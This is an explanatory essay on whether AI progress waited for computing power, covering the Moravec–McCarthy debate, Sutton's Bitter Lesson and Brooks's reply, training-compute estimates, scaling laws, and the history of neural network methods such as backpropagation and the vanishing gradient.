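# Was AI Waiting for Computing Power? Old Theory, Cloud-Scale Computing and the Comparison with Powered Flight

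## What does it mean to say that AI was waiting for computing power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Most of its progress since about 2012 has come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a large mathematical model to examples of a task instead of following rules written by programmers. The models that now dominate are neural networks, and researchers published many of the ideas behind them between the 1940s and the 1990s. A popular explanation for the decades of delay is that AI was "waiting" for computing power. This means that the theory was sound early on, but nobody had enough computing power to run the methods at a useful size, and they began to work once somebody did.

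### The argument as its proponents put it

In Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, around the end of 2015, the cognitive scientist Jamshed Bharucha attributed AI's recent progress to computing power. Google had announced that year that errors in its speech recognition were down to 8 percent, from 23 percent two years earlier, and Bharucha saw no scientific breakthrough behind the improvement: "Raw computing power has caught up with decades-old algorithms." He argued that theory had advanced mostly in small steps since the 1980s, and that faster processing had made the difference by allowing larger networks, bigger datasets and more rounds of training. In *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Wenz (2017) quotes a similar judgement from Patrick Winston, an AI professor at MIT, who saw "no impressive results until computers grew up", which he dated to the previous ten years.

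Jeff Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, tells the story from inside Google. Neural networks caused real excitement in the late 1980s and early 1990s, because they could take in raw data and build up their own representations of it, but the computers of the day could handle only "toy-sized problems". Most researchers moved on to other methods. Two more decades of hardware improvement passed before networks could cope with realistic tasks. (The roboticist Hans Moravec had made an early version of the argument in the 1970s, well before there was any success to explain.)

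In some versions of the argument, the missing computing power came from the cloud, meaning large data centres whose owners rent out computing over the internet. The technology columnist Robert Cringely (2014) wrote that the AI of the 1980s failed because it lacked "enough computer processing power at the right price", and that the cloud and MapReduce, Google's technique for splitting one job across many machines, had since supplied it. Cringely's example fits the argument poorly because the method had changed as well as the machines. The AI that disappointed investors in the 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists dictated, while the successes in his column learned from data without such rules.

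Others compare AI to aviation, where a sound theory of the aeroplane preceded powered flight by about a century. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks likens AI's recent advance to the moment when engines became light and powerful enough for flight. But the engine in his analogy stands for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, not for cloud computing. No one seems to have published the argument that machine learning needed the cloud as aerodynamics needed the engine.

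### What a training run computes

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, which store what the network has learned. Training sets these parameters. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a sentence, and the training program measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and moves on to the next example.

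That direction is hard to find when there are millions or billions of weights. Backpropagation finds it by starting from the error at the output and moving back through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that each layer requires two calculations on the way back, one for its own weights and one for the error signal that the preceding layer needs. Each calculation takes about as much computation as running the layer forwards, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

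Researchers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a machine's speed is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent in fitting a model to its data. For language models there is a short rule for estimating it, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP, and the backward pass adds another 4. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, training compute is therefore

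$$C \approx 6ND.$$

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model of 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, uses the unrounded parameter count and gives a total of $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second ($10^{15}$ FLOP/s) would need about ten years to complete them.

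The rule is approximate. OpenAI's figure leaves out the attention operation, in which the model compares tokens with one another and which typically takes less than a tenth of the total. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports that a component-by-component count for Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from Meta, is 12 percent higher than the rule's estimate. The rule also counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, so the multiplier is 3 for T5, a Google model that uses half of its parameters on each token. It covers only one kind of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to the first stage but counts the later reinforcement learning separately, because there the model generates answers and learns from their scores, and generating text needs only forward passes. These corrections matter little when the machines being compared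 differ by factors of thousands or millions.

### Faster chips, cheaper computation and the cloud

"Computing power" is a loose term. Engineers can make a chip faster, manufacturers can make a given amount of computation cheaper, and a company can wire more chips together. These need not happen at the same time, and the argument about AI often runs them together. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), for example, credits the present stage of AI to GPUs, cloud computing and multi-core processors all at once. (A GPU is a graphics processor, a chip that does many simple calculations simultaneously and so suits neural networks.)

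*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes growth in computing power that came from better hardware from growth that came from greater spending. In the decades after the 1960s, hardware performance improved by a factor of roughly 50,000 on one measure, and the computation that neural networks used grew in proportion. Since computation per dollar rose about as fast as computation per chip, the cost of running such a model stayed fairly stable. After 2012, the computing power behind leading systems grew about tenfold a year until 2019, far faster than chips improved, because developers used more chips and ran them for longer. Their costs rose roughly as fast as the computing power they used.

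So the largest training runs became possible without becoming cheap. Dean's figures show how much of this depended on connecting machines. General-purpose processors had doubled in performance every year and a half between 1985 and 2003, but by 2019 engineers expected the next doubling to take 20 years. Google turned to chips of its own design for neural networks and linked 1,024 of them into a "pod" with a peak speed of more than $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. At that peak, GPT-3's training compute would take about 36 days. A single chip from the same pod would need about a century. (Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both figures are too kind.)

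This is the best case for giving the cloud a role of its own, if "cloud" means cloud-scale computing, in which thousands or more networked processors in data centres run as one machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes initial training runs that occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some developers own those chips and others rent them, so renting is incidental. The report puts the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the explanation should also include someone's willingness to spend that much. *D0 cloud*, a set of course notes from 2026, reasonably treats parallel computing as the technology that made language models "large", but its date of 2022 for the arrival of enough computing power seems too late, since GPT-3 appeared two years earlier.

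### What makes an input the limiting one

Saying that computing power held AI back means that it was the limiting input in producing AI systems, which also takes ideas, data and skilled people. The limiting input is the one whose increase would raise output most if the others stayed the same. How much this claim implies depends on whether the inputs can replace each other.

Take a workshop that assembles bicycles from one frame and two wheels each. With 10 frames and 8 wheels it can make

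$$\min(10,\ 8/2) = 4$$

bicycles. Another frame adds nothing, while another pair of wheels adds a bicycle. Wheels are the limiting input, the six spare frames are literally waiting for them, and no quantity of frames will make up for the shortage.

Now suppose a farm's harvest in tonnes is the square root of its hectares times its workers. With 4 hectares and 100 workers, it harvests $\sqrt{4 \times 100} = 20$ tonnes. A fifth hectare would raise the harvest to 22.4 tonnes, while one more worker would raise it only to 20.1, so if the two cost the same, land is the limiting input. The farm can still double its harvest to 40 tonnes by increasing either input alone, with 16 hectares and the same workers or with 400 workers on the same 4 hectares.

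People who say that AI was waiting for computers usually have something like the bicycle workshop in mind, with the old algorithms as frames on the shelf. Measurements on language models show a mixture of the two cases. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the error $L$:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

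Here $N_c$, $D_c$ and the two exponents are constants fitted to the results. Over a certain range, a larger model can make up for less text, just as more workers can make up for less land. But if the amount of text stays fixed while the model grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the error approaches $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$, which only more data can lower. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

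*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that a fixed compute budget ($C$) forces a choice between parameters ($N$) and training tokens ($D$). Because $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. The compute used to train GPT-3 could instead have trained a model with 350 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. Researchers have to find the split with the lowest error by experiment, and a team that finds a better split can reach a lower error with the same machines.

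Better methods can replace computation in the same way, and researchers measure this as compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a quarter of the training compute, its gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, measured against the old one. This puts improvements in methods and hardware on a single scale, but it fails when the old method could not reach the new performance with any amount of compute, because the gain then has no finite value.

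### Three claims inside one argument

The weakest version, the necessity claim, is that the old methods could not have reached today's results without far more computation. Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher quoted in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made this point about the perceptron, a simple neural network of the 1950s. Its most obvious use was computer vision, which he said needed far more computing power than the technology of the 1960s could provide. Evidence for the claim would be an old method that fails with the computing power of its day and then improves steadily as more becomes available. Strong evidence against it would be an old method that achieves modern results with 1990s computing power and only better settings. A new method that achieved those results with little computation would not refute the claim, but would make it much less interesting, because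 researchers could then have made up for the lack of computing power with a better idea.

The stronger claim, about timing, is that the arrival of affordable computation determined the decade in which the methods began to work. Evidence that computation was necessary is not enough to establish this, because a necessary input can be available for years before anything happens. It would support the claim if applications succeeded one after another, each soon after laboratories could afford the computation it needed, with the less demanding ones first. Long delays after that point would count against the claim, as would successes that closely followed a new dataset or training technique.

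This claim calls for caution because people have made it before. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* recalls a 1989 article in which Naomi Freundlich attributed the revival of neural networks largely to cheap memory, "greater computer power" and better learning rules. That revival faded. Computers had been getting faster all along, so their speed could be used to explain a revival at any date, including those that came to little. To explain the timing, the claim must include how much computation a given result needed and when that amount became affordable.

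The sufficiency claim, which is the strongest and the easiest to make unintentionally, is that the old methods needed only more computation, without important new ideas or data. Winston's remarks do not commit him to it, since he called computing power "the most important enabler" of deep learning, which leaves room for others. Bharucha comes much closer when he denies that fundamentally new insights were decisive. Yet he lists bigger datasets among the things that speed made possible, and a fast processor does not supply the million labelled images that it allows a team to use. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer whom Wenz also interviewed, named large databases alongside computer power. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) grants that cheap computation and data were a key condition, but calls hardware "obviously an incomplete explanation", because many other innovations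 went into the computer vision breakthrough of 2010 to 2012.

Researchers can test this claim fairly directly, unlike the timing claim. They can take a network design and training procedure from, say, 1989, keep the original data, and train the network on a modern machine with as much computation as it can use until the error stops falling. If the error is still well above modern results, the changes that lower it further show what else was missing.

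## Who first argued that computing power was the obstacle, and what was the reply?

AI researchers have argued about computing power since the proposal that gave their field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

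Hans Moravec seems to have made the first detailed case for the opposite view, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, where he was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera. He revised the essay as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), in a version that dates from 1978, which argued that the computers used in AI were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing and hearing. He wrote that many early researchers had shared this worry, but that the field had since put it aside, partly from wishful thinking and partly for fear of losing its funding.

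### A million times too slow

Moravec's estimate starts from the eye. About a million nerve fibres run through the optic nerve, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million pixels. The part of the brain that processes the picture is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He took this to mean a thousand operations per picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the visual system performs

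$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

operations on million-pixel pictures every second.

He compared this with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. Tightly written code needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million pixels would therefore take 160 seconds, and the gap came to

$$10{,}000 \times 160 = 1.6\ \text{million}.$$

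A computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so Moravec reduced the figure to about 100,000 machines.

Moravec's second estimate compared the whole brain with the PDP-10 by how many different states each could reach in a given time, measured in bits per second. He put the brain at 40 trillion bits per second, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch between firing and silence every millisecond. He put the PDP-10 at about 8.5 million. He called the ratio "about a million", though his figures give nearly five million.

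Both numbers are rough, because the first assumes that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina throughout, and the second assumes that a neuron is a simple switch. Moravec also pointed out that part of the gap came from using general-purpose computers. If engineers rewired the components of PDP-10s to do only this job, far fewer machines would be enough. Programs run in interpreted Lisp, a popular language for AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many.

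His complaint about research does not depend on the exact figure. He wrote that the shortage was "distorting our work" because researchers had to look for methods their machines could run fast enough, even where nothing suggested that such methods existed. In his own project, for example, the program spent several minutes on each camera frame, and the effect of a change often showed only after tens of frames, so one trial took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower and stretched a trial to days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try them. He compared AI's position to that of early aviators without a powerful enough engine. The shortage was partly a matter of budgets, since the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times faster than the PDP-10 he measured but cost around \$10 million, against half a million for a new PDP-10 system.

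Moravec hoped to close the gap in ten years. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected mass-produced microprocessors to speed this up, cutting the cost of computing a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers instead of a thousand, with each computer a little weaker than a PDP-10. He also described a system fairly close to a cloud data centre, in which a network would connect the computers and a supervising program would keep a pool of free processors and assign them to users on request.

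### McCarthy's test

McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file dated 29 May, 17 days after the date on Moravec's essay. He saw no guarantee that AI's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision with "even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He therefore doubted the claim that more computing power would be sufficient and rejected the claim that it was necessary. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy used to joke that AI lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins.

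McCarthy did concede that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. His sharpest objection was to a narrower statement. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them, which McCarthy called "simply false". He then used Moravec's own figures to show how one could check. If seeing takes a thousand operations per picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, then the machine could process one picture completely in

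$$1{,}000 \times 160 = 160{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. So anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could demonstrate it on a single picture, slowly. With Moravec's own discount for unnecessary operations, even the older machine would need less than three hours.

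The test is a good one for hand-written programs. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one if it has the same program and enough memory, so slowness cannot explain why nobody had a program that could interpret one picture overnight. (Memory complicates this. The PDP-10 in Moravec's example held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-pixel picture with eight bits per pixel would have taken up most of that. Disks could have helped, but they would have slowed the program further.) Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence about brute-force solutions in his revised version.

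But the test does not address his complaint about research. Programmers find a working program by trying many that fail, and at 44 hours a picture, testing one program on 20 pictures takes more than five weeks. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run the right program once but far too slow for anyone to discover it. McCarthy showed that nobody already had the solutions, but not that faster machines would have made little difference to finding them.

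The test is even less relevant to methods that learn. A neural network does nothing useful until training has set its weights, so before then there is no finished program to run slowly on one picture. Suppose a learning program in 1976 had spent 160,000 seconds on each of a million training images. A single pass through them would have taken about 5,000 years, or about 15,000 with the backward passes included. A computer 100,000 times faster would cut the 15,000 years to about eight weeks. A real network may need much more or much less computation per image, but these illustrative figures show why researchers could not make up for slow computers by waiting longer. They could have tried the method on a few small pictures, but a poor result would not have shown whether a million would help.

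McCarthy's claim that existing computers needed only the right program may be partly true for vision. If a trained network had been available in 1976, a PDP-10 with enough disk storage could in principle have run it, very slowly, but the computers of the day could not have trained it. Moravec later attacked the claim on different grounds in *ripples and puddles*, an article of April 2000. He allowed that the idea that the hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears handle megabytes of raw data every second.

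### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The ten years passed without the machine Moravec had hoped for. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, attributed this to the limited computing power available to individual AI programs. It had stayed near 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) between 1960 and 1990, while general computing power had grown about 100,000-fold. In his view, AI research had "marked time" for those thirty years.

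The reason was money. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his book of that year, Moravec traced the price of the machines that AI researchers used. It fell from about \$10 million in the mid-1960s to \$1 million in the 1970s, \$100,000 in the early 1980s and \$10,000 late in that decade, but each generation was hardly faster than the last. By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for \$1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything weaker. From then on, the power available to their programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

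Moravec matched these speeds to results. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track more complex grey patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. At about 10 MIPS, programs could read printed text well using hand-made detectors for the parts of letters, and at over 100 MIPS they began to learn unusual typefaces from examples. Chess provides a rough comparison, because computer companies lent their best machines to it throughout the stalled decades for the prestige. Chess programs improved steadily up to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

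This evidence bears directly on the timing claim, but it is suggestive rather than conclusive. Moravec chose the milestones himself, after the fact, and the programs changed along with the machines. He attributes progress in chess to "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. And if AI stalled because its budgets shrank, the obstacle was partly funding, since faster computers existed throughout.

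The 1998 paper also makes a new estimate of the brain's computing power. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. As a check, he compared this estimate with Deep Blue, which was equivalent to 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate. Deep Blue's near-even match with Kasparov was consistent with the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But there is no independent basis for that fraction, so the check adds little.

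### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known recent version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton wrote that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps at first, but the gains stop, and as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake them. Search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning are the two kinds of method that Sutton says seem to scale with computation without limit.

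His evidence is a series of contests:

- In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game.
- In Go the same thing happened 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
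- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

Moravec thought that slow machines forced researchers into clever shortcuts, whereas Sutton thinks they choose the shortcuts because these bring results within the length of a project. In 1976 Moravec wanted the extra computation to run brute-force solutions that he believed people already had. In Sutton's account it goes largely into finding solutions that nobody has written down, which avoids much of McCarthy's objection. Sutton also doesn't claim in the essay that more computation is sufficient. He says that in speech recognition, computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

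Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His first objection was that people had designed convolution into networks. Convolution applies the same small filter across a whole image, so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Other human work had moved from writing rules to labelling huge datasets and choosing network designs. He also objected to the cost, which put the largest training runs beyond even big university departments. Chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. He concluded that every solution so far had taken a lot of human ingenuity, and that a fair comparison must count all of it.

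The objections about design and data are strong against the claim that computing power was enough, but they don't weaken the claim that it was necessary. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks keep, so he and Brooks partly disagree about how much built-in structure counts as a lot. Brooks was right that the biggest experiments would move out of universities' reach. But he called this unsustainable, and seven years later companies are still paying for larger ones, using more chips to make up for slower improvement in each chip.

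Later authors have mostly taken positions between the two. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is essential but argues that it cannot alone explain recent progress. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Sutton that built-in knowledge matters less as computation grows, but adds that systems can still gain from specialising. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold may need less and less of biologists' knowledge, yet do better because it works only on that problem. The evidence on both sides is thinner than the confident debate suggests. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes most of it as "assertion and isolated demonstration" and notes that Sutton's case is historical. A list of famous successes for general methods leaves out those that failed even when researchers scaled them up.

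Sutton does not think today's language models are enough either. In July 2026 he left the startup Keen Technologies to co-found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning from its own experience on about 20 watts. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". In an interview about the new company, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has a rival approach to promote, but his view is now strikingly close to McCarthy's, given that he wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

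### How the forecasts look in 2026

Moravec revised both his estimate of the brain's computing power and his prediction of when machines would match it. The dates below come from his papers from the time and his own 2004 review.

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine expected | Date expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about $10^{12}$ | linked processors costing \$1 million | about 1986 |
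| Late 1970s | about $10^{12}$ | a supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | $10^{13}$ | a \$10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | a \$1,000 home computer | before 2030 |

Moravec's first forecast was almost two decades early. In 2004 he cited a new cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which performed over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about \$6 million, a record low for its class. That is about 1.7 trillion operations a second per million dollars, slightly more than he had expected for 1986. His last forecast looks much better, because he got the decade for the hardware about right. Each of the 1,024 chips in Google's 2019 pod had a peak speed of about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, his figure for a whole brain. The comparison overstates the chip's performance, since its peak speed is for simple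 arithmetic and Moravec was counting general instructions. The chip was also not a home computer.

This is weaker support for his theory than it seems. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, and another revision of that size would move the date again. More importantly, he was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one turned out to take the most computation. At the speed he estimated for the brain, training GPT-3 would take about a century.

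Moravec also wrongly expected AI to wait until computation became cheap. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought that nobody would tie up a \$20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Instead of waiting, developers began spending far more on computation. The reason is in the same paper, where Moravec foresaw that big central computers would train a program once on large datasets and that its makers would then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. A training run that serves millions of users is a much better investment than one artificial person, but he did not apply this to his forecast.

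McCarthy's doubt is harder to settle. A billion times the power of a 1 MIPS machine is $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the Google pod was a hundred times faster than that. By Sutton's account, more computation helped the ideas of 1976 more in some fields than in others. Deep search won at chess, and the statistical approach to speech was already beating its rivals in the 1970s. In vision, the field McCarthy and Moravec were arguing about, researchers discarded the early methods instead of running them faster. So McCarthy was probably right that the vision programs of his day would have failed even with a billion times the power. His view that a PDP-10 might be enough has less support, since nobody has shown human-level intelligence on a machine that slow.

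## How much of the theory existed before the computers did?

By the end of 1997, researchers had published a way to train neural networks with several layers, a network design suited to images, and another suited to sequences such as speech. All three are still used in some form. But nobody could reliably train a network of more than a few layers, and nobody had a theory that could predict how well a trained network would perform. Researchers solved most of the first problem between 2010 and 2017 and are still working on the second.

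### From the first artificial neuron to backpropagation

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) introduced the artificial neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treating a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or stays silent. They showed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some network of these switches behaves as the expression describes. Liu (2024) restates the result in modern terms in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*. Each unit has whole-number weights and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. If the connections form loops, the network has a memory and can do whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do with a tape of limited length. But McCulloch and Pitts had no practical way to find the weights from examples.

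Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) described a network that could learn its weights. The machine that followed, the Mark I Perceptron, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. During training, it strengthened or weakened the weights to fit the sample data.

The perceptron had a limit that no amount of speed could remove. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single layer of weights can recognise only some patterns. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, where $\theta$ is its threshold. To stay silent when both inputs are 0, it needs $\theta \ge 0$. To fire for either input alone, it needs $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then

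$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta,$$

so it also fires when both inputs are 1. No weights solve this problem, and a faster computer would only try the wrong ones more quickly.

Adding a hidden layer, between the input and the output, removes the limit, but nobody knows what the hidden units' correct outputs are. Backpropagation solves this problem, and several people found it. Control theorists already knew a closely related method in the 1950s, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) reports that people in various fields had suggested the underlying technique since the late 1960s, if not earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970, but he wrote his thesis in Finnish and never published it, so Liu says he has "priority but no paternity". Paul Werbos developed the method independently in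 1971 and included it in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but had trouble publishing it until about 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986 with a paper in *Nature* that showed hidden units learning useful features.

Much of this delay had little to do with computers. Few people read Linnainmaa's thesis, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks, according to Communications of the ACM.

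In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network for recognising shapes. It combines convolution with units that tolerate small shifts, which is essentially the design of modern convolutional networks. Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation, but in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. In the same year George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved the best-known universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired.

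### The vanishing gradient

Networks of the 1980s usually had only one or two hidden layers, and backpropagation worked poorly when researchers added more. The main reason was the simple function at the end of each unit. The usual choice was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x)) \le 0.25.$$

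As the error signal moves back through the network, the chain rule multiplies it at each layer by a weight and by the slope of this curve. If the weights are about 1 and every slope has its highest possible value, ten layers shrink the signal to

$$0.25^{10} \approx 0.00000095$$

of its original size, or about one millionth. Real slopes are usually lower, since the sigmoid reaches 0.25 only where the unit's input is zero. At an input of 5 the slope is 0.0066. (A real layer adds up signals from many paths, so the exact loss varies.) The earliest layers, which have to extract the features that all the others use, therefore hardly learn.

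Larger weights don't solve the problem. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25 but would push the units' inputs towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. With weights of 8 and slopes still at 0.25, the signal would double at every layer and grow about a thousandfold over ten layers, which makes training unstable.

A faster computer helps only up to a point. In the ten-layer example, the first layer learns about a millionth as fast as the last, so a machine a million times faster could in principle make up the difference by taking more steps. With 20 layers, it would have to be a trillion times faster. Taking bigger steps instead would make the last layers overshoot. Rounding can also stop the early layers from learning at all. If a weight is 0.6, its gradient is one millionth and the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) is 0.01, the weight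 should change by $10^{-8}$. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.6 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer rounds the result back to the original weight at every step. More precise arithmetic would postpone this, but the signal would still shrink at the same rate.

This counts against the sufficiency claim for any method that needs many layers, as today's language models do. The remedies were changes in design. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991 for networks that read sequences, where it is worse because each step of the sequence acts as another layer. The LSTM, which he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries its memory forward by adding to it instead of passing it through a sigmoid at every step, so the error signal can keep its size along that path over hundreds of steps.

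### What came later

Most of the methods that made very deep networks trainable appeared in the 2010s.

| Year | Method | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Rectified linear units in deep networks | A unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active |
| 2010 | Better starting weights | Signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer when training begins |
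| 2012 | Dropout | Training switches off random units, so the network cannot rely too much on any of them |
| 2014 | Adam | Each parameter gets its own step size, based on its recent gradients |
| 2014 | Attention | A translation network can draw on any word of the source sentence instead of one fixed summary |
| 2015 | Batch normalisation | Rescaling signals over each batch of examples makes training steadier |
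| 2015 | Residual connections | Each block of layers adds a correction to its input, so the error signal has a direct path back |
| 2017 | Transformer | Attention replaces step-by-step reading, so a GPU can process all positions of a text at once during training |

Residual connections show that such a remedy can take very little computation, since they require only one extra addition per unit. If a layer computes $f(x)$ and $f$ has a slope of only 0.01, ten layers shrink the signal to $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$ of its original size. If each layer outputs $x + f(x)$ instead, the slope is 1.01, and after ten layers the signal is $1.01^{10} \approx 1.10$ times its original size.

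Starting weights are a similar case. A unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of about size 1, with random weights of 1 or −1, typically produces a sum of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. Without a squashing function, the signal would grow by a factor of $10^{15}$ over ten layers. Dividing the weights by $\sqrt{1000}$ prevents this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to a 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, so part of the remedy was available well before 2010.

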